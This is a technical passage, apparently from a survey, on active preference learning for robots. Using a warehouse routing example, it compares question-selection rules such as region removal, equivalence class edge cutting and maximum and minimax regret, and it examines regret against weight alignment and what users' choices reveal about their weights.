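In their 2019 paper, Wilde and colleagues applied the removal idea to regions. The robot multiplies each region's probability by its likelihood (p, 1 − p, or ½ for a cut region) and again skips the rescaling. It then looks for the path whose comparison with the user's current favourite will remove the most from the total on average. Wilde and colleagues reasoned that regions vary drastically in volume, so a question can remove a lot of volume while barely changing the regions' probabilities.

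The formula for this rule implies a weakness that their paper does not discuss. If the robot weights the two answers by their predicted probabilities, the total left after each answer equals that answer's predicted probability. The score is therefore 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities, as it was for volume removal, and it is highest when the robot predicts that both answers are equally likely. This happens with a good question, where the dividing plane separates the likely regions into two equal groups. But it can also happen when the plane cuts most of the regions, because the robot assigns each cut region a likelihood of ½ whatever the answer.

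In the warehouse, suppose A is the current favourite, the four regions are equally likely and p is 0.9:

| Question | Regions cut | Predicted chance of "A" | Removal score | Information gained about the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | C | 40% | 0.48 | 0.37 bits |
| A or C? | B | 40% | 0.48 | 0.37 bits |
| A or D? | B and C | 50% | 0.50 | 0.27 bits |

The robot would ask about A and D, the least informative of the three. The gap can be much wider on a larger map. With 100 equally likely regions, a question that cuts 98 of them and leaves one on each side scores 0.50 but gains only 0.01 bits. A question that cuts none and leaves 40 on one side and 60 on the other scores 0.49 and gains 0.51 bits.

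The formula is the same as for volume removal, but the answer looks random for a different reason. A user choosing between two identical routes is guessing, whereas most users may have a firm preference when a question cuts a region. Their answer looks random only because the robot doesn't record where in the region their weights might be.

Both removal rules are adaptive submodular, which means that the expected benefit of a question never grows as the robot collects more answers. If one answer would leave a part a of the robot's unscaled total and the other would leave the rest, b, the expected amount removed is 2ab/(a + b). This amount shrinks whenever a or b does, and earlier answers can only make a and b smaller. For objectives of this kind, a greedy robot is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best strategy could achieve with the same number of questions.

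However, the guarantee covers only the amount removed, and discarding half of what remains at random ten times would also remove 99.9% without learning anything about the user. Wilde and colleagues claim the property only for a robot that can choose both paths. This excludes the version they tested, in which one path is always the current favourite.

### Region removal against volume removal

Wilde and colleagues compared the two removal rules in simulation, using the layout of a real industrial facility. They combined each of the three user-drawn specifications (26 to 52 constraints) with two trips, three randomly chosen weight vectors and ten repetitions, for a total of 180 trials of 30 questions each. They treated 0.5 as the critical probability for the true region, because a region with a probability above 0.5 must be the robot's best guess.

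In the first experiment, the simulated users had an average accuracy of about 0.9 and made more mistakes when two paths had similar costs, as in the model by Sadigh and colleagues. In the second, the users' accuracy was constant.

| Simulated user's accuracy | Trials converged, region removal | Trials converged, volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Varies, about 0.9 on average | 70% | 40% |
| Always 0.9 | 80% | under 45% |
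| Always 0.8 | 42% | 20% |

The middle row is doubtful. The paper's text gives these figures (with a stricter threshold of 0.6 for region removal), but it also describes both rules as converging less often than in the first experiment, which contradicts region removal's rise from 70% to 80%. Still, the paper consistently puts region removal ahead.

In the first experiment, under region removal, the median probability of the true region passed 0.5 at question 17 and 0.9 after 21 questions. Under volume removal, it stayed below 0.2 for all 30 questions. Most individual trials ended with a probability close to either 1 or 0. In some of the harder trials, the robot took a long time to show the user their best path, but it learned quickly once it had.

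This is fairly good evidence for aiming at regions when the goal is to find the best path for one trip. The test suited region removal, though, because it measured success by the probability of the true region. The researchers also had to adapt volume removal to their setting, so it chose from a sampled list of paths and always included the current favourite. Both rules give high scores to questions the user would answer more or less at random, so comparing them can't show how much that weakness hurts performance. A comparison with information gain would have been more informative.

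Wilde and colleagues also tried region removal on a map of a university campus with 2,000 points and 50 randomly generated zones. In half of the trials, the true region reached a probability of at least 0.9 within 50 questions.

### Cutting edges between regions

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray proposed a rule that aims at regions without losing track of the weights inside them. They call it equivalence class edge cutting. In the warehouse, with a user who makes no mistakes, it works like this:

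1. Sample some weight vectors and run the planner on each to find its region. Suppose the robot draws 48 and they happen to match the regions' areas exactly, with 12 in A, 15 in B, 17 in C and 4 in D.
2. Draw an edge between every two samples that lie in different regions. This makes 815 edges. Samples in the same region get no edge, because the robot doesn't need to tell them apart.
3. For each possible answer to each question, add up the edges it would cut. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two samples.
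4. Ask the question that cuts the most edges on average, delete the samples that the answer rules out, and repeat until no edges are left. All the remaining samples are then in the same region.

If the samples aren't equally likely, the robot weights each edge by the product of its two samples' probabilities and adds up these weights instead of counting edges.

The best first question is "B or C?", which cuts 678 of the 815 edges on average. "A or C?" would cut 677.5, and "A or B?" would cut 665.5. The three questions tie under volume removal, because each of their lines halves the square.

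The rules differ more on the second question. The user with weights (4, 12) prefers B to C, which leaves 24 samples (15 in B, 8 in A and 1 in D) with 143 edges between them.

| Second question | How it splits the 24 samples | Edges left on average |
|---|---|---|
| C or D? | 9 and 15 | 38 |
| A or B? | 16 and 8 | 10 |

A robot using volume removal would ask about C and D, because that question splits the samples most evenly. But C can no longer be the best path, and D almost certainly isn't. With edge cutting, the robot asks about A and B, the only two paths that still have a serious chance of being the best. If the user picks A, the robot needs no more questions. If they pick B, as this user does, 15 samples in B and 1 in D remain, and a question about B and D determines which path is best.

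This also shows how edge cutting handles a region that a question splits. The line w1 = 5 runs through B's region, with 8 of its samples on one side and 7 on the other. After an answer about C and D, the robot deletes the samples on the side the answer rules out, so it doesn't need the ½ rule. B's samples have no edges between them, so the split itself removes none, but deleting a sample removes its edges to other regions.

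The robot can count the edges without listing them. The total is (48² − 12² − 15² − 17² − 4²) / 2 = 815, and the same formula works for the samples that each answer would leave. The work per question therefore grows linearly, not quadratically, with the number of samples.

Golovin, Krause and Ray use two constructed examples to show why simpler rules can fail. In the first, 99 of 100 equally likely hypotheses belong to one class and the last belongs to another. There are 100 questions, each of which checks whether one particular hypothesis is true. Asking about the hypothesis that is alone in its class identifies the correct class at once. But every question is equally good at ruling out hypotheses, so a robot that ignores the classes would need about 50 questions on average.

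The second example shows how greedy rules can fail when they look only at the probabilities of the classes. Suppose there are 1,024 classes, each with one hypothesis marked 0 and one marked 1. One question reveals the mark. Ten others reveal the binary digits of the class number, but in a code that can be read only by someone who knows the mark. These eleven questions are enough to identify the class. But none of them would change the class probabilities if the robot asked it first, so the greedy robot finds no value in them. At best it checks the classes one at a time, which takes more than 500 questions on average. A learner that stores only class probabilities also has nowhere to record the mark, even if it asks for it.

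The second example also applies to information gain measured on the classes, so using it instead of the removal score in the earlier table would not be safe in every problem. But the example's answers are an artificial code and don't come from a weighted sum of features. Whether the same difficulty ever arises on real maps is an open question.

For edge cutting, the paper proves that the average number of questions is at most

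2·ln(1/p_min) + 1

times that of the best possible strategy, where p_min is the smallest probability of any hypothesis. With 48 equally likely samples the factor is 8.7. This is very loose for the warehouse, where three questions are enough, but achieving a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is NP-hard. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) later took up edge cutting for neural networks that choose their training examples in batches.

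The robot can avoid cutting regions altogether by asking an expert for the right action in a particular state, as Melo and Lopes propose in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They merge sampled rewards that make the same actions optimal in every state, and add up their probabilities. All the rewards in a group imply the same correct answer to every question of this kind, so these questions, unlike comparisons between two paths, never cut a group. The robot can therefore look for questions that divide the groups evenly between the possible answers.

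### Mistakes and repeated questions

Golovin, Krause and Ray allow for mistakes by using flipped-answer copies of each sample, which have to cover every possible pattern of wrong answers. The warehouse has six questions, so if the robot asks each at most once, there are 2⁶ = 64 patterns, and 48 samples become 3,072 copies. At an accuracy of 0.9, the copy with no mistakes gets 53% of its sample's probability, and a copy with one particular mistake gets about 6%. Every copy implies a definite answer to every question, so edge cutting can run as before.

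But two samples with different mistakes can produce the same six answers, so no question can tell those samples apart. The paper therefore redefines the classes, grouping complete sets of answers by the decision the robot would make after hearing all of them. Under the resulting guarantee, the robot makes the same decision as if it had asked every question once, with close to the least possible questioning. The guarantee doesn't cover whether that decision is right for the user.

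The bound also becomes much weaker, because p_min is now the probability of the rarest copy. In the warehouse example, that copy is a sample with six wrong answers and has a probability of about one in 48 million, which raises the factor to 36. The bound then guarantees only that the robot will need at most 36 times as many questions as necessary, which doesn't help when it can ask only six.

The number of copies doubles with every additional question, so the researchers also offer a faster approximation called EffECXtive. It scores a question by the expected sum of the squared probabilities after the answer, which rises as the robot becomes more certain. With the four equally likely regions and the ½ rule, "A or B?" scores 0.36 and "A or D?" scores 0.33, so EffECXtive picks "A or B?" instead of the coin flip that region removal picks. It would still fail on the example with the marks, because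 it also uses only the probabilities of the candidates.

The researchers tested how well EffECXtive could identify which of four economic theories each of 1,000 simulated people followed when choosing between pairs of gambles. EffECXtive was more accurate than information gain, which was more accurate than random questions. Three other rules did worse than random questions, including the one that maximises the probability of the hypotheses ruled out. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than EffECXtive.

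Wilde and colleagues point out that edge cutting focuses on asking each question at most once, while their method allows repeats, which can correct independent mistakes. A designer could allow repeats in edge cutting by listing the same comparison several times, but each extra entry doubles the number of copies. Region removal avoids this doubling, but it has no bound on the number of questions the robot will need.

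### When several paths will do

Edge cutting assumes that each weight vector belongs to only one region. Javdani, Chen and colleagues extended it to overlapping regions in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014). They define a decision region as the set of hypotheses for which a decision would succeed. In the warehouse, regions overlap if two paths tie, or if the user would accept any path nearly as good as the best one. The robot can stop asking questions once a single path is acceptable for all the remaining weights.

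Using only edges between pairs would make the robot stop too early here. Any two of the tie points (10, 15), (15, 10) and (7.5, 25/3) share an optimal path, so the robot would draw no edges, even though no single path is optimal for all three.

Javdani and colleagues replace edges with hyperedges, which can join more than two points. In this example, one hyperedge joins all three. An answer that rules out any of the points cuts it, and the other two have a path in common. In general, their method works as follows:

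1. Group the samples that accept exactly the same paths.
2. Find the largest number of paths that any sample accepts and the largest number of groups that accept any one path. Take the smaller of the two numbers and add 1 to get k, the size of the hyperedges. In the example both numbers are 2, so k is 3.
3. Draw a hyperedge for every collection of k groups that have no path in common. A collection may include the same group more than once.
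4. Ask the question that cuts the most hyperedge weight on average, where the weight is the product of the groups' probabilities.

The researchers prove that no hyperedges remain exactly when one path is acceptable for every remaining sample. If the regions don't overlap, k is 2 and the method is the same as edge cutting. The average number of questions is at most (k·ln(1/p_min) + 1) times the minimum. More overlap raises k, which weakens this guarantee and makes the hyperedges slower to count, since the time for a direct count grows with the number of groups to the power of k. They use algebraic shortcuts to reduce the work.

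The guarantee assumes that each hypothesis determines the outcome of every question. If users make mistakes, the robot would need copies again, or some other way to model errors. Javdani and colleagues tried the method on finding a suitable item in a database through comparisons and on locating an object by touch with a robot hand, where several hand positions may work equally well.

### What recent methods optimise

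Much recent work goes back to learning about the reward itself. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes information gain as the state of the art for rewards with few parameters. To calculate it, a robot has to sample many plausible rewards, which is difficult when the reward is a neural network. The usual substitute is to train several networks and ask the question for which their predictions differ most. Zhou and Biyik instead track the uncertainty in a small subspace of one network's parameters and sample from there. In simulated control tasks, their method needed no more answers than any of four established alternatives and ran much faster.

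*Asking Smarter Questions* still chooses questions by information gain but changes the robot's starting belief. The user first demonstrates the task, and the robot works out which features they handled inconsistently. It then spreads its belief widely over the weights of those features, keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. As a result, choosing by information gain favours questions about the inconsistently handled features. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. But these features don't always affect which option is best, so some of the questions could still be about differences within a single equivalence region.

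Park and Collins (2026) use a more targeted score in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They study assistive robots, where the effect of a setting on a person is unknown until the person tries it. Their method collects the settings that it is unsure the user would prefer to the last one tried, then picks the trial that should most reduce uncertainty across that set. With 30 simulated users, it learned their preferences from fewer trials than methods based on information gain. It refines the boundary between settings better and worse than the last one tried, which resembles a query's dividing line more than the border of an equivalence region.

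None of these three methods groups rewards by their best option. Another approach scores questions by regret, which accounts for how much a user would lose from a wrong choice. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (Ellis et al.) cites earlier work that proposed such a method after finding that rules based on uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal.

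## Different regions, nearly equal results

A learner that groups weights by their best path and only counts correct regions scores every wrong region the same, even though some mistakes are much worse for the user than others. Suppose the warehouse robot learns the weights (11, 11) and therefore takes path A. If the user's weights are really (9, 11), path A has a cost of 60, while their best path, B, has a cost of 58. If the user's weights are (1, 1), path A also has a cost of 60, but their best path, D, has a cost of only 25.

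Regret tells them apart. It is the cost of the path the robot chose minus the cost of the best path, with both costs judged by the user's true weights. Weight error compares the weights themselves, by the distance or the angle between the two vectors. Here are both measures for four users of a robot that has learned (11, 11), with time's weight of 1 included in the angles:

| User's true weights | Best path | Distance from (11, 11) | Angle from (11, 11) | Regret |
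|---|---|---|---|---|
| (19, 19) | A | 11.3 | 1.5° | 0 |
| (20, 11) | A | 9.0 | 16.2° | 0 |
| (9, 11) | B | 2.0 | 5.7° | 2 |
| (1, 1) | D | 14.1 | 31.6° | 35 |

The user at (9, 11) is by far the closest to the learned weights but loses more than the users at (19, 19) and (20, 11), who lose nothing. The angle to the learned weights predicts loss no better than distance does, since it is larger for the user at (20, 11) than for the one at (9, 11).

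Researchers define regret as either a difference or a ratio. The path error that Wilde and colleagues used in their driving simulations is a ratio. Here it is 3% for the user at (9, 11) and 140% for the user at (1, 1). *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the difference. A ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, but it depends on costs that no choice can avoid. If every route crossed a loading bay that added 100 to its cost, the ratio for the user at (1, 1) would drop from 140% to 28%, although they would still lose 35. The loading bay wouldn't change the difference, but doubling all the weights would double it. Because the weight of time is fixed at 1, the difference is in seconds, so "regret" means the difference from here on.

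### Why a near miss is cheap

Regret can't be large unless the weights are far off or the two paths are very different. Let ŵ be the learned weights and i the path the robot chooses with them, and let w be the user's weights and j their best path. Then

regret = (tᵢ − tⱼ) + (φᵢ − φⱼ)·w.

The robot chose i because it costs no more than j under the learned weights, so

(tᵢ − tⱼ) + (φᵢ − φⱼ)·ŵ ≤ 0.

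Subtracting something that is zero or negative can't make the regret smaller. Doing so cancels the travel times and leaves

regret ≤ (φᵢ − φⱼ)·(w − ŵ) ≤ ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖ · ‖w − ŵ‖.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never more than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the regret is at most the length of the feature difference between the two paths times the length of the weight difference.

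In the warehouse the largest feature difference is √13, or about 3.6, so the user loses at most 1.8 seconds when the robot's weights are off by 0.5, whichever borders lie between its weights and the user's. For the user at (9, 11) the bound is 2 × 2 = 4, twice the actual regret, because paths A and B tie at w1 = 10 and only the half of the error beyond that border adds to the regret.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved a theorem that seems to contradict this. They measure weight error by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 for a perfect match. They show that the loss in reward has no upper limit for any alignment below 1, however close.

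The two results are compatible because the theorem puts no limit on the features. If every travel time and every distance driven in a zone were a thousand times longer, the borders between the regions would not move. A robot that learns (11, 11) for a user at (9, 11) would still pick A instead of B, and the angle between the two weight vectors would still be 5.7°. But the user would lose 2,000 seconds. The feature difference would grow from 2 to 2,000, and the bound would grow with it. In any one warehouse the features are fixed, which also fixes the largest loss a small weight error can cause.

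Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they did not work out which kinds of features would allow a tighter worst case. Limiting the feature difference is enough to tighten it. If both weight vectors have length 1 and time is one of the features, the distance between the vectors is √(2·(1 − alignment)), and the regret is at most this distance times the feature difference. Because of the square root, the multiplier is still 0.2 at an alignment of 0.98, so alignment can make the estimate seem closer than it is. In one of their examples, a robot has a limited turning circle and two features, path length and jerkiness. The user's weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98, but one leads to a regret of 0.08 and the other to 0.52.

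The problem also occurs outside worst cases. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random weight vectors for each of three robot tasks and used them both as users' true weights and as estimates. They then compared the alignment between user and estimate to the share of the best possible reward that the user would receive. Across 1,000 combinations of user and planning problem per task, the average correlation was only 0.41 to 0.45, and for some combinations it was negative.

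The ratio can be limited even with unlimited features, as long as no feature or weight is negative. Suppose each of the user's true weights is between m and M times the learned one. Switching from the learned weights to the true ones then multiplies any path's cost by a factor between m and M, so under the true weights the robot's path has at most M/m times the cost of the user's best path. For (11, 11) and (9, 11), the limit is 11/9, or 22% extra, and the actual extra cost is 3%. Alignment doesn't guarantee such a limit, because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction even if one has a small positive weight where the other has zero.

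### Asking about the costliest mistake

If large regret is what matters, the robot can look for questions that guard against it. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde and colleagues proposed this procedure:

1. Sample a set of weight vectors and run the planner on each.
2. For every pair of samples, work out how badly each one's best path would do if the other were the user's true weights, and add the two regrets (as ratios).
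3. Multiply the sum by the probability of each sample, given the answers so far.
4. Show the user the two paths from the pair with the highest score, update the probabilities, and repeat.

After the last question, the robot averages the weights by their probabilities and takes the path that is best for the average.

In the warehouse, with all weights equally likely, the highest-scoring pair of weights is (0, 0) and (20, 20). A user at (0, 0) prefers D, with a cost of 20, to A, with a cost of 60, which gives a ratio of 3. A user at (20, 20) prefers A, with a cost of 60, to D, with a cost of 120, which gives a ratio of 2. The ratios add up to 5, slightly more than the 4.92 for B and C. The user with weights (4, 12) picks A over D because A has a cost of 60 and D has a cost of 64. The next questions are "B or C?" and "A or B?", after which only B is left.

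The score comes from extreme users, so it is sensitive to arbitrary settings. If the limit on both weights were 40 instead of 20, the pair B and C would score 7.75 and the pair A and D only 6.67, so the robot would ask about B and C first. If the score used differences instead of ratios, the two pairs would tie under either limit.

Wilde and colleagues had introduced region removal only a year before. They criticised it because on some problems no question changes the probabilities of more than a few regions, so the robot learns slowly. Maximum regret avoids this because it isn't designed to eliminate many regions at once and, like other methods that work with sampled weights, it has no cut regions.

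Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with the information-gain rule from *Asking Easy Questions*, which they label "entropy", on three simulated tasks. Driver is the four-feature driving task on which they also compared weight errors with path errors. Extended Driver adds features such as lateral acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car. In Mobile, a robot crosses a map with 18 marked areas, which gives 19 weights. They ran each experiment 200 times, with 10 questions per run.

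| Task | Path error | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correct answers, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Maximum regret ahead from question 2 to 8, entropy slightly ahead in the last two | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Extended Driver | Maximum regret close to 0 by question 8, entropy at a median of about 0.05 after question 10 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mobile | Maximum regret at 0 in nearly all trials after 5 questions, entropy at a mean of about 0.15 after 8 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

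On Driver, the two rules tied on path error, although the entropy rule found more accurate weights. On Mobile, both rules did equally badly on weight error, but one of them nearly always found the right path. These results clearly show that two rules can differ on one measure but not the other.

The columns of correct answers show the average probability that the simulated user picked the path that was better for them. These users made more mistakes when two paths were close in cost. Maximum regret tends to select pairs that are far apart, so its questions were easier on Driver even though it does not explicitly optimise for ease. The advantage shrinks on Extended Driver and disappears on Mobile, where nearly every question was easy anyway.

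In a later test, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues ran both rules on a driving task with ten features and 20 questions, and let the simulated users say that two options were about equal. Alignment was 0.77 for information gain, 0.67 for maximum regret and 0.64 for random questions. Both rules earned 97% of the best possible reward, against 94% for random questions. So maximum regret again did as well as information gain with worse weights, though it had done better on Extended Driver. When users could answer with a slider that showed how strongly they preferred one option, both rules earned 100% of the best possible reward, with alignments of 0.86 for information gain and 0.76 for maximum regret. Neither paper tested maximum-regret questions on people.

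Ellis and colleagues point out that the rule is limited in practice because it needs a planner that can find the best option for any weights. Shortest-path algorithms can do this on a map, but for a robot arm or a learned policy, finding the best option may take a lot of computation or be impossible.

### A limit on the worst case

The robot can also use regret to decide how to act before it has finished asking questions, and when to stop asking. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) uses a rule called minimax regret. For each option, the robot finds the maximum regret, the most the user could lose from that option under any weights that fit their answers. It then takes the option with the smallest maximum regret.

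For a fixed path, regret is the path's own cost, which is linear in the weights, minus the lowest cost of any path. The lowest sheet above the square bulges upwards, so the difference is convex and its maximum is always at a corner of the set of remaining weights. For the user with weights (4, 12), who makes no mistakes, the maximum regrets develop like this:

| Answers so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
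| None | **40** | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| B over A | 40 | **30** | 50 | 40 |
| B over A, B over C | 30 | **10** | 50 | 40 |
| B over A, B over C, B over D | 20 | **0** | 50 | 40 |

If the robot has to commit to one path before the first answer, it takes A. If it has to commit just after that answer, it takes B. After two answers it hasn't ruled out D's region, but it can guarantee that B will be at most 10 seconds worse for the user than their best path. If 10 seconds is acceptable, it can skip the third question.

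A more common rule in robust planning, called maximin when it uses rewards, judges each path by its worst cost instead of its worst regret. After the user chooses B over A, both paths have a worst cost of 60, so this rule ranks them equally despite that choice. Minimax regret ranks B higher because it compares each path with the best path for the same user.

Regan and Boutilier tested the rule on 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered questions of the form "is this reward at least b?". The robot asked about rewards that were still very uncertain and that either its own policy or the rival policy behind the worst case would collect often. On average it found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions. The total length of the ranges of possible reward values was then still 67.8% of the original, because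 the robot had not asked about most of the rewards. A robot that always halved the widest range shrank the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

It also found nearly optimal policies in fewer than 50 questions, but needed more questions to prove this. A robot that stops asking only once it has proof will therefore often keep asking after it has found a good option.

The guarantee holds only if the user's answers are right. For the user who clicked A instead of B by mistake, the robot would calculate a maximum regret of 0 for path A, although this user loses 12 seconds on every trip. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers for future work.

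Computing minimax regret is NP-hard for decision processes. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, made it faster by using nondominated policies, their name for supported options. The user's maximum regret over the robot's choice is always measured against an option that is best for some possible reward, so the robot only has to compare its choice with supported options, solving one small linear program for each.

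In their experiments, the number of supported policies grew from about 2 with two unknown reward parameters to about 6,100 with eight. So they also studied a robot that works from a partial list. They prove that if the list contains a policy within ε of the best for every possible reward, the robot's choice has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the smallest possible. This bound can be tightened to ε, because the maximum regret calculated from a partial list is at most ε too low for any policy, and never too high. If the warehouse robot didn't know about path D, for example, ε would be 10, the gap between C and D at (0, 0). The robot would calculate a maximum regret of 30 for A instead of 40, and would still correctly choose A at the start.

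In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2%. Regan and Boutilier's follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, adds policies to the list and prunes others while the user answers questions.

### Letting the designer decide what counts as the same

Regret suits a robot that has to pick one path. A designer who wants to predict a user's choices, or rank a whole list of options, needs a different idea of when two weight vectors are close enough. Ellis and colleagues express the designer's choice as a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors are similar in the way that matters. Their robot asks the question Q with the highest

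Σ_q E[ P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | Q, w″) ].

The sum runs over the possible answers q, and w, w′ and w″ are independent draws from the robot's current belief. The two probabilities in the numerator give more weight to pairs in which both vectors predict the answer, and the denominator is the overall probability of that answer. The formula gives the expected similarity between two weight vectors drawn after the user has answered. It needs only one batch of samples per question, because every expectation uses the belief from before the answer.

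In the warehouse, suppose an error-free user has chosen B over C and the remaining weights are equally likely. Let f be 1 if two weight vectors agree and 0 if they don't, where "agree" can mean having the same best path or the same ranking of all four:

| Question | Chance of agreeing on the best path | Chance of agreeing on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 92% | 51% |
| C or D? | 61% | 42% |

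"A or B?" scores higher in both cases, but its lead is much smaller when the ranking matters, because the order of C and D is then worth knowing. Once the robot is sure that B is best, the first version of f is always 1 and no question can raise the score, but with the second version more questions can still be useful. With the first version, the formula is the EffECXtive score applied to equivalence regions, except that it uses sampled weights and works without the ½ rule. Ellis and colleagues show that the formula also gives information gain when f is the log-probability of the weights after the answer.

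The experiments used three versions of f. The first measures how well each of two rewards predicts the answers that a user with the other reward would give to a set of questions. The second uses EPIC, an existing distance between rewards that ignores differences due to shaping. The third, called ρ-projection, turns each reward into the probabilities that a user would choose each trajectory from a fixed set, so it captures both how the trajectories rank and how far apart they are.

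All three experiments collected answers in one setting and tested the result in another. In a synthetic test with 15 features, the answer-prediction and ρ-projection versions beat information gain on both of their measures, and each did best on its own measure. In a simulation of a robot arm that feeds a patient, the user compared movements of one make of arm, and the robot then had to apply the learned reward to another make. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures. The last test used comments from two Reddit forums. Simulated judges of writing quality compared comments about pets' health, and the learner then had to predict their preferences on comments about philosophy.

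There the new versions again beat information gain, but the answer-prediction version ended up ahead of ρ-projection on ρ-projection's own measure, after being behind for the first few questions. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the cause may be choosing one question at a time, since the best next question isn't always part of the best series. They also think some measures may suit some domains better. Whatever the cause, a designer can't assume that plugging the final measure into the formula gives the best result on that measure.

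The experiments also don't separate the effect of grouping similar rewards from the effect of extra information. The new versions compared rewards on examples from the setting where the robot would use them, whereas information gain used nothing from that setting, so some of the improvement may come from this difference. A test in a single setting, with "same best option" as the standard, would have been better evidence about equivalence regions.

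### Tolerances with a guarantee

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) allows for a small regret when choosing what to ask. A robot learns from demonstrations by an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, and it chooses where each demonstration should start. The goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct, meaning that the probability of a regret of ε or more is at most δ.

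In each state, the robot compares its planned action with every alternative. For each comparison, it labels the plan correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than ε·(1 − γ), and not correct otherwise. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because losses of ε·(1 − γ) at every step add up to ε after discounting. The robot then asks for the demonstration that should tell it most about the labels, so it doesn't try to find out exactly how good an action is once it knows the action is good enough.

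Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations, but it is extremely loose. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a fairly reliable expert (β = 4 in their model) and ε and δ both 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. In their experiments on random grids of this size with two possible starting points, a version of the method reached that standard within 50 single-action demonstrations. That version gives more weight to states the robot is likely to visit. Without this weighting, the method did about as well as one that simply learns about the rewards.

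On 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, learning about rewards and learning about regret worked equally well on both counts. This makes sense because almost every reward in such a grid affects some decision. Aiming at regret helps when much of what the robot could learn would not affect what it does.

Among recent methods that learn from comparisons, *CRED* cites maximum regret as an alternative but maximises information about the weights, and judges success by the correlation between learned and true rewards. Zhou and Biyik found that information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random questions with all five of their learning methods, but the other rules they tried were based on disagreement and entropy, not regret. Park and Collins's rule, which concentrates on unresolved borders between better and worse settings, needed an estimated 413 questions to reduce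 the error in predicted preferences to 10%, compared with 563 for information gain and 958 for random questions. Regret has become more common as a measure of results than as a rule for choosing questions. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), for instance, reports it alongside alignment.

### Choosing a tolerance

Approximate equivalence regions can't be defined by calling two weight vectors equivalent when neither user would lose more than ε by taking the other's path, because this relation isn't transitive. With ε = 3, the weights (5, 11) and (9, 11) are equivalent because they share path B. The weights (9, 11) and (11, 11) are also equivalent, because the first user would lose 2 seconds on path A and the second would lose 2 on path B. But (5, 11) and (11, 11) are not equivalent, because the user at (5, 11) would lose 10 seconds on path A. A smaller ε doesn't help, because there are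 always weights on either side of a border whose users would lose almost nothing by swapping paths. Chains of such pairs connect all four regions, so grouping everything that a chain connects would put the whole square in one group.

One way out is to attach the tolerance to paths instead of pairs of weights, as in the overlapping decision regions of Javdani and colleagues. Each path gets the set of weights for which it costs at most ε more than the best path. This moves every border of the path's region outwards, and the set stays convex because each condition is still a half-space:

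| Path | Share of the square where it is best | Share where it is within 10 seconds of the best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% |
| B | 31% | 54% |
| C | 35% | 58% |
| D | 8% | 25% |

Stopping once all the remaining weights are in one of these larger sets is the same as stopping when the minimax regret is at most ε.

Another way is to shorten the list of paths. For every user, at least one of A, B and C is within 10 seconds of the best path, so a designer who accepts that tolerance can delete D. Having the same best path from the short list is then an ordinary equivalence relation, apart from ties, and the regions don't overlap. But someone has to decide which paths to keep, and two users who disagreed about D may now be in the same region or in different ones.

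How large ε should be depends partly on how much time another question would save. After the answers "B over A" and "B over C", path B loses 10 seconds in the worst case. But if the remaining weights are equally likely, only 6% of them favour D, and the average loss is 0.2 seconds per trip. If the user takes ten seconds to answer the third question, it takes about 50 trips to save that much time. A robot that makes hundreds of deliveries a day would do so within a day, but one that makes a single trip would not. The worst case matters more if there is no good reason to assume the weights are equally likely, or if a rare large loss would be serious.

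Very small tolerances are also hard to reach, because the user has to compare paths they find almost equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people answer these questions least reliably, and the robot would be asking them only to settle its least important decisions.

However, the regret can be small even when the paths are quite different. The user at (9, 11) loses only 2 seconds if the robot takes A instead of B, but B is 20 seconds faster and drives two units through zone 1. These differences almost cancel out for this user, but they may not for somebody who works in zone 1, and the regret calculation doesn't include that person's weights.

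## What a user's answers reveal about their weights

Regret depends on the user's true weights, which the robot never observes. It observes only the user's choices, and some kinds of choices can't determine the weights, however many the user makes. Something is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. The weights, the user's ranking of the options and the best option can differ in whether they are identifiable.

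### What perfect choices leave open

Suppose the user steers the robot across the warehouse by hand and always takes the path that is best for them. If they take A, the robot learns only that their weights lie in A's region. They will take A every time, so repeating the demonstration reveals nothing more.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that in any task with more than one state or more than two actions, some rewards have exactly the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

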